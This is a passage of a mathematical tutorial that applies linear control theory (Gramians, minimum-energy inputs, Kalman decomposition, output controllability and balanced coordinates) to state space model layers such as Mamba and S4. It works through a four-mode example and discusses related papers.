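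There is no need to add up infinitely many terms to find them. Multiplying the series for P by A on the left and Aᵀ on the right moves each term one place along and leaves only the first term, BBᵀ, missing. The series for Q behaves in the same way, so

P = A P Aᵀ + BBᵀ

Q = Aᵀ Q A + CᵀC

These are the Lyapunov equations. For a stable system, each has exactly one solution. The difference X between any two solutions of the first equation would satisfy X = AXAᵀ, and therefore X = A^k X (Aᵀ)^k for every k. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so X = 0.

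If the system is not stable, the equations can still have solutions, but these no longer measure energy. For example, a single mode with decay factor 1.1 and write weight 1 gives the sum 1 + 1.21 + 1.46 + …, which grows without limit. The equation P = 1.21 P + 1 still has the solution P ≈ −4.76, but this can't be an energy because a sum of squares is never negative. For such systems one can sum over a finite number of steps, which always gives a finite result, or use one of the alternative definitions that *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) mentions.

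P is also the covariance matrix that the state of a stable system settles at when the inputs are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the state variables, and its off-diagonal entries show which variables rise and fall together. Empirical Gramians, which researchers estimate from data run through a trained model, are based on this idea.

### The closed form for diagonal systems

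When A is diagonal and there is one input and one output, entry (i, j) of A^k BBᵀ (Aᵀ)^k is b_i b_j (a_i a_j)^k. Summing over k gives a geometric series, so

P_ij = b_i b_j / (1 − a_i a_j)

Q_ij = c_i c_j / (1 − a_i a_j)

If the decay factors are complex, the second factor in each product is replaced by its complex conjugate. Chahine and colleagues use these formulas to compute a layer's Gramians repeatedly during training, which is faster than solving the Lyapunov equations in general form.

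In the four-mode example the row and column of P for mode 4 are zero because b_4 = 0, and those of Q for mode 3 are zero because c_3 = 0. For modes 1 and 2, with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, the relevant block is

P = [5.26, 1.82; 1.82, 1.33]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose we want particular values in these two modes and don't care where mode 3 ends up. The least-squares argument still works if we keep only the first two rows of R_m, and the cost then depends on the inverse of this 2-by-2 block. Montanari and colleagues give the general formula for such partial targets. Here the inverse is

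[0.36, −0.49; −0.49, 1.42]

so that reaching the values (x, y) costs 0.36 x² − 0.98 xy + 1.42 y². The table compares four targets when the inputs have different numbers of steps to reach them.

| Steps allowed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.81 | 11.31 | 1.00 | 37.25 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 4.87 | 0.94 | 14.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.48 | 0.86 | 6.03 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 3.35 |
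| No limit | 0.36 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 2.76 |

The first entry is the energy of the inputs 2.5 and −1.25 from the previous section. With no limit on time, reaching the same target takes about a twentieth of that energy. The lowest-energy sequence is a long run of small positive inputs, peaking at 0.21 four steps before the end, followed by a final input of −0.13. The effect of the early inputs mostly decays in mode 2 but persists in mode 1, and the last input removes what is left in mode 2.

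### Why opposed values are dear

Reaching (1, −1) takes an input energy of 2.76, more than the 0.36 for (1, 0) and the 1.42 for (0, 1) combined. This is because every input adds the same amount to both modes, so the modes can differ only through their different decay rates. Early inputs must be positive to raise both modes, and later inputs, after mode 2 has decayed, must be negative to lower both. The negative inputs cancel part of what the positive ones added to mode 1, so the positive ones have to be larger.

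This appears in the formula as the middle term, −0.98 xy, which lowers the required input when x and y have the same sign and raises it when they have opposite signs. Random inputs give the two modes a correlation of 0.69, so a state in which they have opposite signs is also less common. If the write weights had opposite signs, (1, −1) would take less input to reach than (1, 1).

Reaching (1, −1) takes 2.76 units of energy partly because its length is 1.41. Scaled to length 1, it takes 1.38, slightly less than (0, 1). The target of length 1 that takes the most energy is (−0.36, 0.93), which takes 1.61 and also has opposite signs. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) describes the states reachable with one unit of energy as an ellipsoid. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of P, and the length of each half-axis is the square root of the corresponding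 eigenvalue. For modes 1 and 2 it is an ellipse with half-axes of 2.44 and 0.79, and both modes have the same sign along the long axis.

Since the read weights of modes 1 and 2 are also equal to 1, their block of Q is the same as their block of P. The state (1, 1, 0, 0) produces output energy 10.23, while (1, −1, 0, 0) produces 2.96, because the two modes partly cancel in the output. In this system, opposed values therefore take more input energy to reach and also produce less output energy. The earlier state (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0), whose current output is zero, later produces output energy 0.12.

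### What each further requirement costs

The minimum input energy needed to set mode 1 to 1 depends on where the other modes must end. It is 1/P_11 = 0.19 if they are all free, 0.36 if mode 2 must end at 0, and 2.82 if modes 2 and 3 must both end at 0. In general, the energy needed to set variable i to 1 and the rest to 0 is the i-th diagonal entry of P⁻¹, as *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) points out, and this can be much larger than 1/P_ii.

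For a diagonal system with one input, the diagonal entry has an explicit formula. It is (1 − a_i²)/b_i², multiplied by

((1 − a_i a_j) / (a_i − a_j))²

for every other mode j. Mode 2 contributes a factor of (0.55/0.4)² = 1.89, and mode 3, whose decay factor of 0.8 is closer to 0.9, contributes (0.28/0.1)² = 7.84. A neighbour at 0.89 would contribute 396. Every such factor exceeds 1, so each mode that must end up empty adds to the bill, and modes with similar decay factors add the most.

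More time reduces the energy needed but doesn't remove this effect. The three inputs that reached (1, 0, 0) in the previous section have an energy of 1,781. With unlimited time, reaching that state takes an energy of 2.82, still 15 times the energy needed to set mode 1 alone.

A limit on total energy is also looser than a cap on each input. As noted earlier, inputs between −1 and 1 cannot bring mode 1 to 11. Yet reaching 11, with the other modes free, takes a minimum energy of only 121 × 0.19 = 23, while 100 inputs of about size 1 have a total energy of about 100. The minimum-energy sequence breaks the cap because it ends with an input of 2.09. So a state that requires more energy than inputs of ordinary size can supply is out of their reach, but one that requires less may be out of reach too.

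### Controllable on paper, out of reach in practice

The Mamba channel from the end of the previous section passes the rank test, but it needed inputs above 100 trillion to fill one mode and empty the rest in 16 steps. The product formula gives a minimum energy of about 5 × 10²² for reaching the same target with unlimited time. A single input of 230 billion has the same energy, and no text produces inputs that large.

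This is not specific to these weights. *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure* (Beckermann and Townsend, 2016) proves bounds for several families of matrices whose eigenvalues or singular values fall off exponentially. One family is the Cauchy matrices, with entries s_i t_j / (x_i − y_j). When the decay factors are real and between 0 and 1, P is a Cauchy matrix with x_i = 1/a_i, y_j = a_j, and the write weights included in s and t.

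For the Mamba channel, whose decay factors run from 0.90 down to 0.20, their theorem implies that the k-th eigenvalue after the largest is at most 4 × 0.091^k times the largest. So at most five of the 16 eigenvalues are within a factor of 10,000 of the largest, which corresponds to a hundredfold difference in input size. The bound holds for any fixed B, so it would still apply after training the write weights. By duality it also holds for Q and any fixed C, so a single output shows at most five directions at comparable strength.

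Olshevsky (2015), in *Eigenvalue clustering, control energy, and logarithmic capacity*, explains this by building on the polynomial picture of the previous section. The columns of R contain successive powers of the decay factors. On an interval, a high power is very nearly a combination of lower powers. Between 0 and 1, for example, some polynomial of degree 14 matches x^15 to within two billionths. The sixteenth column of R is therefore almost redundant, even though the rank test correctly counts it as independent. Waiting longer helps only slowly if there are many modes. One of Olshevsky's examples is a system with 10,000 modes, one input, and a symmetric A with at least half of its eigenvalues between −1 and 1. After 250,000 steps, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian is still below about 10⁻³⁷.

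More inputs help much more than more time. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if A is symmetric and stable, each of the k inputs enters at a single node and a is the largest magnitude among A's eigenvalues, then the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most

a^(2(⌈N/k⌉ − 1)) / (1 − a²)

where ⌈N/k⌉ is N/k rounded up. The proof rests on counting columns. The first ⌈N/k⌉ − 1 steps supply fewer than N columns, so they miss at least one direction entirely. Only later terms reach it, and by then each has shrunk by a power of a. With a fixed number of inputs, the worst-case cost thus grows exponentially with the number of states. To keep it constant, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the number of states. The bound is loose when a is close to 1. For 16 states, one input and a = 0.9, it implies only that the worst case costs at least 4.5.

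Having few inputs does not always make states hard to reach. In another example by Pasqualetti and colleagues, an input enters the first node of a chain and each node passes half its content to the next. With 20 nodes, the worst-case input energy for a state of length 1 is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. If each node passes on all of its content instead, the chain stores the last 20 inputs, one per node, so P is the identity matrix and every state of length 1 takes an input energy of exactly 1. Olshevsky uses this second chain to show that no bound can depend on the eigenvalues alone, since both chains have only the eigenvalue 0.

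Diagonal systems can come close to this behaviour if their decay factors are complex. Suppose 16 factors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99 and the write weights are all equal. The columns of R are then orthogonal for 16 steps, and the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian P is only 1.35 times the smallest. Long runs of real decay factors, such as Mamba's, make the eigenvalues far more unequal. S4-type layers and the Linear Recurrent Unit can avoid this because they allow complex factors, but whether a trained layer does depends on the factors it learns.

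### When the computation fails

The condition number of P, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is a rough measure of how much rounding errors can grow when a computer inverts P. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. For the Mamba channel with B fixed at 1, the condition number exceeds 10²³, so a program that inverts P in the usual way returns mostly noise.

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tested how often this problem occurs in large networks. They generated random networks that need only one input to pass the rank test, computed the minimum-energy input for random targets, and counted a run as a success if the computed final state was within a millionth of the target. With few inputs the computation always failed. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one once about 20% of the nodes had their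 own input, and the jump was sharper in larger networks.

Higher numerical precision barely moved this threshold, because the condition number rises exponentially as inputs are removed, while each extra digit of precision only raises the tolerable condition number tenfold. When 15% of the nodes had inputs, the average control path to a target just 0.01 away was about 100,000 long. A truly linear system can follow such a path, but the path leaves the region where a local linear approximation holds.

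The rank test did not detect the problem, because the controllability matrix R was well-conditioned in these networks even when the Gramian was not. Sun and Motter show this exactly for a chain in continuous time, where R is the identity matrix but the condition number of the Gramian grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In discrete time, the same matrices describe the chain that passes on all its content, and its Gramian is perfectly conditioned. The continuous-time chain is worse conditioned because each node accumulates its predecessor's content gradually, which blurs the input more at every stage. Sun and Motter's failure rates therefore don't transfer directly to a discrete layer, and one has to compute the layer's own Gramian.

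Rounding can also make the rank test unreliable, as it does for the Mamba channel, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) warns of the same problem in large systems generally. Sun and Motter propose calling a system controllable in practice only if the Gramian has full numerical rank, meaning that no eigenvalue falls below a threshold set by the available precision. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) similarly limits the condition number. Under both criteria, whether a system counts as controllable depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

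### What a large entry does not tell

Neither the diagonal of P nor the diagonal of Q reliably shows how important each state variable is. In the four-mode example, P has a larger entry for mode 3 (2.78) than for mode 2 (1.33), although mode 3 never affects the output. Q has an entry of 1.96 for mode 4, although no input ever reaches that mode. The trace of P, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is also an unreliable guide. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that choosing inputs to maximise it does not guarantee controllability.

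A further problem is that the entries depend on the coordinates. If h = T g, the Gramians for the new state g are

P_g = T⁻¹ P (T⁻¹)ᵀ and Q_g = Tᵀ Q T

If we record the content of mode 2 in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger. Its entry in P rises from 1.33 to 133, far above mode 1's 5.26, and its entry in Q drops to 0.013, but the system responds to every input as before. The size of an entry in P depends on the units in which we measure that state, so Chahine and colleagues' description of large entries as marking states that inputs easily influence is true only relative to those units.

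Coordinates that mix the modes can also change the diagonal entries of the Gramians. For the sum and difference of modes 1 and 2, these entries are 10.23 and 2.96 in P, and 2.56 and 0.74 in Q. The difference has zeros in B and C, but its entries in P and Q are non-zero because the Gramians also depend on A.

The minimum input energy needed to reach a particular state is the same in all coordinates, since the changes in h and P cancel in hᵀ P⁻¹ h. The worst case over all states of length 1 does depend on the coordinates, because changing them changes which states have length 1. For any controllable system, one can choose T so that P becomes the identity matrix, with condition number 1. The rounding errors then arise in calculating T instead, and Q changes to compensate. In a power grid the coordinates have a physical meaning, so it makes sense to ask which nodes are hard to control. In a neural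 network the units of a hidden state are a by-product of training, and a P with very unequal eigenvalues matters only to the extent that something downstream depends on the directions that are hard to reach.

*Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) therefore uses both matrices to decide which parts of a state to discard. It first changes to coordinates where P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, so each state variable is as easy to steer from the input as it is to observe in the output. The diagonal entries, called the Hankel singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. These eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates T turns PQ into P_g Q_g = T⁻¹ PQ T, which has the same eigenvalues.

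## If inputs reach the state and outputs read it, do the inputs control the output?

P describes the path from the inputs to the state, and Q the path from the state to the outputs. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, join the two paths for Mamba. They argue that if one can control the state through B, and the state strongly influences the output through C, "then we can effectively control the output". They equate the second condition with observability, and use the argument to motivate their Influence Score, which measures how much each token affects later outputs.

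The conclusion is correct for a system with one output, although for a simpler reason than the one given. It can be false for a system with two or more outputs.

### Which modes link input to output

The argument is partly sound, as the response of a diagonal system shows. Mode i contributes c_i b_i a_i^j to the response at lag j. If the decay factors a_i are distinct, a mode affects the response only if b_i and c_i are both non-zero. Gilbert showed that with several inputs and outputs, each mode contributes a column of C times a row of B. This product is zero if either factor is zero.

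In the four-mode example, the products c_i b_i are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so only modes 1 and 2 contribute to the output's response to the inputs. Mode 4 can still affect the output if its starting value is not zero. A starting value of 1 adds 0.7^j to the outputs, and Gilbert treats this term as a disturbance because it does not depend on the inputs. Editing the state directly, bypassing B, can therefore change the output through mode 4 but not through mode 3.

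The condition on distinct decay factors is essential. Suppose two modes both have the factor 0.9, with B = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1). Both modes respond to the input and have a weight in the output, so both products are non-zero, but the response is 0.9^j − 0.9^j = 0 at every lag. The input adds the same amount to both modes, and the output is their difference, so no input ever changes the output.

Löber's *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2015) gives an example from epidemiology. A standard model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and control measures change the rate of infection. Over time, the measures affect the size of all three groups. But if the output is the sum of the three, it always equals the size of the population, so the measures cannot change it.

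Systems connected in series can have a similar problem. Gilbert describes two systems, each controllable and observable by itself, in which the first passes its state along a channel that the second does not respond to, so the input has no effect on the final output. This requires more than one channel between the two, since with a single channel one of the systems would have to be uncontrollable or unobservable.

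### Kalman's four parts

Checking the entries of B and C one by one is therefore not enough in general. Kalman's decomposition instead uses the reachable and unobservable subspaces to split the state into four parts.

| Inputs reach it | Outputs reveal it | In the four-mode example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Modes 1 and 2 |
| Yes | No | Mode 3 |
| No | Yes | Mode 4 |
| No | No | None |

To construct suitable coordinates, we start with a basis for the states that are both reachable and unobservable, which here means mode 3. We then add vectors until the basis covers the whole reachable subspace. These added vectors give the reachable and observable part. Next, we add vectors to cover the rest of the unobservable subspace, which gives the part that is neither reachable nor observable. Any remaining directions form the last part, which affects the output but does not respond to the input.

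When A is diagonal with distinct factors, the four parts don't interact. In general A can move content from one part to another, but only in certain directions. Nothing passes from a reachable part to an unreachable one, because the inputs would then reach the latter too. Nor does anything pass from an unobservable part to an observable one, because the outputs would then reveal the former. Content in the reachable and observable part can therefore leak into the reachable but unobservable part, but it can't come back. The whole response from input to output runs through the first part:

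C A^j B = C_1 A_1^j B_1

where A_1, B_1 and C_1 are the blocks of the three matrices that belong to that part.

In the example with two equal factors, no part of the state is both reachable and observable. The inputs reach only the sum of the modes, and the outputs read only the difference. The inputs therefore have no effect on the outputs, even though both rank tests give 1 out of 2.

### The smallest system with the same response

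A system is minimal if no system with fewer state entries has the same response. Kalman showed in 1963 that a system is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable. If it fails either test, the first part of the decomposition is a smaller system with the same response.

For the other direction, multiply the observability matrix by the controllability matrix. The entry of OR in row i and column j, counting from zero, is C A^(i+j) B, so the product depends only on the response. For the four-mode example its top left corner is

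| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.719 |

If a system with n state entries has this response, the table is the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n. The first two rows are independent, so the system needs at least two state entries. Each row from the third onward is 1.4 times the previous row minus 0.45 times the row before that, so the rank stays at 2. In a controllable and observable system with N state entries, O and R both have rank N, and so does their product, so no smaller system can produce the same response.

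Kalman also proved that all minimal systems with the same response are the same system in different coordinates. The version that tracked the sum and difference of modes 1 and 2 is one such system. An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs, with the state starting at zero, can therefore recover the decay factors 0.9 and 0.5 and the products c_1 b_1 and c_2 b_2. The experimenter cannot detect modes 3 and 4, which a researcher with access to a network's weights can find.

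Whether the hidden parts can be safely deleted depends on what else they affect. Gilbert warned that in a physical machine, a hidden variable that grows large may affect the rest of the system through nonlinear effects that the linear model leaves out. An SSM layer has no such effects because the software uses h only to compute the next state and the output. Deleting modes 3 and 4 therefore does not change the output, as long as the state starts at zero.

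### A test for the output itself

Instead of reasoning through the state, one can test the output directly. If the state is zero before step 0, the output after m inputs is

y_(m-1) = CB u_(m-1) + CAB u_(m-2) + … + C A^(m-1) B u_0

The system is output controllable if some inputs bring the output, at a chosen time, to any chosen value. With p outputs this requires the blocks CB, CAB and so on to span all p dimensions. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem the first N blocks are enough, so for D = 0 the condition is

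rank [CB CAB … C A^(N-1) B] = p

Montanari and colleagues trace this test to a 1960 paper by John Bertram and Philip Sarachik, so it is as old as Kalman's test. If D is not zero, the first block becomes CB + D and the list needs one more block, C A^N B. A system with B = 0 can then pass the test through D alone, without using its state.

With a single output, the test matrix has one row, so its rank is 1 if any number in the response is non-zero. In the four-mode example, CB = 2, so an input of 5 brings the output from 0 to 10 in one step. If the state is not zero, the input only has to make up the difference between the target and what the state would produce on its own. This system is neither controllable nor observable, so neither property is necessary for controlling the output.

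Löber reaches the same conclusion with a two-variable model of a nerve cell. The control acts on the first variable, and the state becomes uncontrollable if that variable stops influencing the second. An output that contains both remains controllable, because the first variable can offset whatever the second contributes. Modes 1 and 2 can offset mode 4 in the same way.

Controllability and observability together are also not sufficient for the inputs to control the output. Take a single state number with A = 0.9 and B = 1, and let two outputs both equal the state. The system is controllable, since one input can set the state to any value, and observable, since either output reveals it. But the outputs are always equal, so no input can make them 1 and 0. The system fails the test because the test's matrix is the single column (1, 1), which has rank 1 instead of 2. A second input would not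 help if it fed the same state number. Mabrok and Zafari write their model with M inputs and M outputs, so their inference covers cases like this one.

The claim becomes correct with a different second condition. **If the state is controllable and the rows of C are linearly independent, the output is controllable.** Because the rows are independent, every output y equals Ch for some state h, and because the state is controllable, some inputs reach h. Observability is not required. Modes 1 to 3 of the example alone form a controllable system with C = (1, 1, 0), and its output is controllable even though mode 3 is unobservable.

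With one output, "independent rows" means that C is not zero. Observability implies this, which is why Mabrok and Zafari's conclusion holds for one Mamba channel with its matrices held fixed. With several outputs, observability requires the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on to together span the state space, but two outputs can still duplicate each other. A state with N entries can set at most N outputs independently, even if the system is observable.

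### Setting an output once and making it follow a sequence

The test concerns the output at one moment. A layer in a language model produces an output at every token, so controlling one output may not be much use if the outputs before and after it are wrong. The ability to produce any output sequence is a stricter property, and a system can have output controllability without it. A Lund University lecture, *Linear Systems, 2019* (2019), lists this ability among the possible definitions of controllability that control theorists did not adopt.

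With one input and one output, the output can follow a chosen sequence whenever CB is non-zero. The input at each step is the target minus what the past inputs contribute to the current output, divided by CB. In the four-mode example, CB is 2, so holding the output at 1 requires a first input of 0.5. At the next step the state alone would produce an output of 0.7, so the second input is 0.3/2 = 0.15. The next two inputs are 0.13 and 0.116, and later inputs settle towards 0.083. If CB is zero but CAB is not, the same method works with a delay of one step.

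The recipe can still require inputs that grow without limit. Change the read weight of mode 2 from 1 to −0.9, so that C = (1, −0.9, 0, 1) and CB = 0.1. The output remains controllable, and bringing it to 1 at one distant moment takes an input energy of only 0.33. Holding it at 1 from the first step takes inputs of 10, −35, 109, −337 and so on, each about three times as large as the one before. The inputs grow because mode 2 fades faster than mode 1. An input of 10 makes the output 1 at first, but the two modes then cancel less, and without a correction the output would jump to 4.5. Correcting this takes a larger input, −35, which causes a larger error at the following step.

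With one input and two outputs, exact following is impossible in general, however large the inputs are, because over m steps there are only m inputs to choose and 2m output values to match. If the two outputs are the contents of modes 1 and 2, two inputs can bring them to any pair of values, as when 2.5 and −1.25 produced (1, 0). But to reach (1, 0) in two steps, the outputs had to be (2.5, 2.5) after the first.

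Staying at (1, 0) is not possible either. Mode 1 loses a tenth of its value at each step, so holding it at 1 takes a constant input of 0.1, while holding mode 2 at 0 takes an input of 0. Both modes receive the same input, so the only pairs that can persist are those where mode 1 is five times mode 2. The input can set the outputs to any pair at every second step, but that choice determines the pairs in between.

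Löber suggests that following a chosen output exactly should be impossible when there are more outputs than inputs, but leaves the general question open because the thesis deals with nonlinear systems. For linear systems in discrete time, the counting argument proves that it is impossible. Having at least as many inputs as outputs is necessary but not sufficient, as the case of two inputs feeding one state number shows.

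### What an output value costs

The least-squares argument that gave the cost of a state also gives the cost of an output. Replacing R_m by C R_m, and letting the number of steps grow without limit, the minimum input energy for an output y is

yᵀ (C P Cᵀ)⁻¹ y

In the four-mode example, C P Cᵀ = 5.26 + 2 × 1.82 + 1.33 = 10.23. With one input and one output, this is also the sum of the squared responses, 2² + 1.4² + 1.06² + …, so a system that responds more strongly takes less input energy (the sum of squared inputs) to steer. Producing an output of 1 takes an energy of at least 0.25 in one time step, 0.17 in two, and 1/10.23 = 0.098 with no limit on time.

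The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in modes 1 and 2 also give an output of 1, but reaching them takes an input effort of 0.36 and 1.42, respectively. The route that takes the least effort leaves 0.69 in mode 1 and 0.31 in mode 2, and puts 0.51 into mode 3 as a by-product. Many states give the same output, and the inputs only need to reach the one that takes the least effort.

An output can be very easy to control even when the state is uncontrollable for all practical purposes. In the Mamba channel with every entry of B fixed at 1, filling one mode and emptying the other 15 took an energy of about 5 × 10²². If every entry of C is also 1, then CB = 16, and a single input of 1/16 brings the output to 1 with an energy of 0.004.

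The minimum input energy rises again when several outputs must take different values. Suppose the four-mode example has a second output with weights (1, 1.01, 0, 1), almost a copy of the first. The two rows are independent and the system passes the rank test. But to keep the first output at 0 while bringing the second to 1, the inputs must put −100 into mode 1 and 100 into mode 2, which takes a minimum energy of about 27,600. As with states, the eigenvalues of C P Cᵀ reflect this high energy requirement, but the rank test does not.

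### Steering a target and estimating it

The test also applies to matrices other than the system's output map C. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, stress that "output" controllability makes sense for any matrix F and any target z = Fh, whether or not anyone measures z. The target might be the content of one mode, the sum of two, or a direction that a researcher associates with a feature of the text. If the rows of F are independent, inputs can bring the target to any value exactly when the rows of FR are also independent, and the minimum input energy needed to reach z is zᵀ (F P Fᵀ)⁻¹ z.

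Steering a few targets is often much easier than steering the whole state. In their 2025 paper on duality, Montanari and colleagues simulated networks in which a tenth of the nodes had an input. Setting a small group of target nodes took far less energy on average than setting every node. They also drove a chain of nodes from one end and found that the energy needed to set the sum of all the nodes' states stayed constant as the chain grew.

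The corresponding question for observation is whether the outputs determine the target Fh, that is, whether it is functionally observable. Montanari and colleagues show that the duality between controllability and observability of the full state extends to targets in only one direction. If the outputs of a system determine a target, then the inputs of the dual system can steer that target, but the converse can fail.

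The four-mode example shows why. If the target is the sum of modes 1 and 3, the outputs do not determine it. In the dual system, where B is (1, 1, 0, 1), inputs reach mode 1 but not mode 3, but they can still give the sum any value by changing mode 1. Inputs can steer a sum if they reach some of the modes in it, whereas estimating the sum requires outputs that reveal all of them.

The observability Gramian of the original system, W, is also the controllability Gramian of the dual. According to Montanari and colleagues, the states that can be steered in the dual match those that can be estimated in the original exactly when F maps the directions that W covers and those on which W is zero to orthogonal subspaces. For a target that is a single weighted sum of the state variables, this means the sum must not mix observable and unobservable directions. The content of mode 1 alone satisfies this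 condition, but the sum of modes 1 and 3 does not. Their result is for continuous time, but the argument uses only the Gramian, so it also holds for discrete steps.

Their own counterexample is a network of five nodes with one sensor. Three of the nodes, including the target, feed the sensor with equal weights. If the target node's own decay or growth rate differs from those of the other two, the outputs are enough to distinguish it from them. If all three have the same rate, the outputs determine only their sum. In the dual system, the input then changes all three nodes equally, but it can still give the target node any value.

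The same asymmetry affects the energies, and the 2025 paper's rule for them is too broad. The rule is that if the rows of F have length 1 and are orthogonal, the energy for observing a target is the reciprocal of the energy for steering it in the dual. For modes 1 and 2, with the content of mode 1 as the target, steering takes an energy of 1/5.26 = 0.19, because mode 2 may end up anywhere, so the rule gives an observing energy of 5.26. But the smallest output energy of a state with 1 in mode 1 is 2.78, which occurs when mode 2 holds −1.36 and partly masks mode 1 in the output. The rule holds for this target only if the Gramian has no off-diagonal term linking the two modes. Otherwise, leaving mode 2 free reduces the energy needed for steering, while not knowing mode 2 makes mode 1 harder to estimate.

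### What a probe finds in the state

A linear probe is a target with a single row w. Mabrok and Zafari remark that probes can reveal what information a hidden state encodes, but not how the inputs control that state or how it evolves. Probes are similarly limited on the output side, because a probe reads h directly, while the rest of the network receives h only through C.

Mode 3 is the clearest case. It contains a weighted sum of all past inputs, with weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and a probe can recover this sum perfectly, but the output never depends on it. Correlation with the output does not reveal this either. The table shows results for random, independent inputs, next to the output energy from adding 1 to each mode by hand.

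| | Correlation with the current output | Output energy from adding 1 to the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.96 | 5.26 |
| Mode 2 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
| Mode 3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Mode 4 | None (always empty) | 1.96 |

Mode 3 is the best single predictor of the output but has no effect on it. It receives the same inputs as modes 1 and 2 and decays at a rate between theirs, so it rises and falls with their sum. A researcher who relied on correlations would choose to intervene on mode 3 and find that setting it to any value leaves every output unchanged. Changing mode 4 does alter the output, but a probe would detect nothing there because mode 4 never varies without an intervention.

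Functional observability is the exact condition under which every state change that alters a probe's reading also alters the output. If w passes the rank test for functional observability, it is a combination of the rows of O, so w = gO for some row vector g. Any state change v with w v ≠ 0 then has O v ≠ 0, so at least one of the next N outputs changes. If w fails the test, some state change alters the reading without altering any output. For example, a probe for the sum of modes 1 and 3 fails because raising either mode by 1 raises the reading by 1, but only the change in mode 1 affects the output.

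So finding a feature in the state does not show that the feature affects the output. Showing that requires changing the state in a specified direction v and checking whether C A^j v is non-zero for some j, or running the model and comparing the outputs. In a trained layer, c_3 would rarely be exactly zero, and almost any direction would have some effect. How much a direction matters then depends on how strongly the inputs drive it and how strongly it affects the outputs.

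## Which combinations of state variables carry most of the effect of input on output?

P measures only the effect of input on the state, and Q only the effect of the state on output. The entries of either one can therefore be misleading, as with P for mode 3 and Q for mode 4 in the four-mode example.

The example is closer to a trained layer if the read weight of mode 3 and the write weight of mode 4 are 0.01 instead of zero. The two misleading entries do not change, but each of these modes now contributes to the response with a weight c_i b_i of 0.01, a hundredth of the weight of mode 1 or mode 2. A useful ranking has to combine both matrices because a direction can be easy to drive but hard to read, or the reverse.

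### Output energy per unit of input energy

Producing a state h takes an input energy of at least hᵀP⁻¹h, and the state then leaves an output energy of hᵀQh. The ratio of the two is the output energy that the inputs buy per unit spent. To find the directions with the best and worst ratios, set the derivative of the ratio to zero. This gives Qh = λP⁻¹h, or

PQh = λh

where λ is the ratio itself. The eigenvalues of PQ are therefore energy ratios, and their square roots are the Hankel singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_N. If the size of a sequence means the square root of its energy, inputs of size 1 can leave behind outputs of size σ_1 at most.

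In the original four-mode example, the values are 5.98, 0.62, 0 and 0, with the zeros coming from modes 3 and 4. P and Q have the same block for modes 1 and 2, so the other two values are the eigenvalues of that block. The best direction has components of 0.93 in mode 1 and 0.36 in mode 2. Reaching it takes an input energy of 0.17 if mode 3 is left free, and it produces an output energy of 5.98, a ratio of about 36. The perpendicular direction, with −0.36 in mode 1 and 0.93 in mode 2, has a ratio of only 0.39.

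These values are the same in all coordinates, and one can compute them without using a state. The table OR from the previous section has C A^(i+j) B in row i and column j. If O and R continue without end, each column belongs to one input, counting back from the present, and each row to one output, counting forward. This infinite table is a Hankel matrix. Stanford's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) defines the corresponding operator in continuous time as the map from past inputs to future outputs.

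The squared singular values of this table are the eigenvalues of

(OR)(OR)ᵀ = O P Oᵀ

and since XY and YX always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, these are also the non-zero eigenvalues of P OᵀO = PQ. The table contains only the response, so any two systems with the same response have the same non-zero Hankel singular values. Its rank gave the number of state variables the system needs, and its singular values measure how much it needs each of them.

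That difference motivated *Principal component analysis in linear systems* (Moore, 1981). An arbitrarily small change to a model can change the dimensions of Kalman's subspaces. With the two weights of 0.01, the example passes both rank tests and has no smaller exact equivalent. Its Hankel singular values are 6.02, 0.63, 0.0014 and 0.00002, so for most purposes it still behaves like a two-state system.

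### Balanced coordinates

Moore looked for coordinates in which P and Q are equal and diagonal. Three steps produce these coordinates when the system is controllable and observable.

1. Factor P as LLᵀ and describe the state by g, with h = L g. The controllability Gramian becomes the identity, so every direction takes the same input energy to reach. The observability Gramian becomes LᵀQL.
2. Rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of LᵀQL. Its eigenvalues are those of PQ, so the observability Gramian becomes diagonal with entries σ_i². A rotation does not change the identity matrix, so the controllability Gramian stays as it is.
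3. Multiply the i-th variable by the square root of σ_i. This raises its entry in the controllability Gramian from 1 to σ_i and lowers its entry in the observability Gramian from σ_i² to σ_i.

Both Gramians, P and Q, are now diag(σ_1, …, σ_N). Driving variable i alone to the value 1 takes an input energy of 1/σ_i and then produces an output energy of σ_i, so the directions that are hard to reach are also hard to observe.

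If the system fails either rank test, one first removes the parts that do not link input to output. In the four-mode example this leaves modes 1 and 2. Since their P and Q are already equal, a rotation is enough, and the balanced variables are

g_1 = 0.93 × (mode 1) + 0.36 × (mode 2)

g_2 = −0.36 × (mode 1) + 0.93 × (mode 2)

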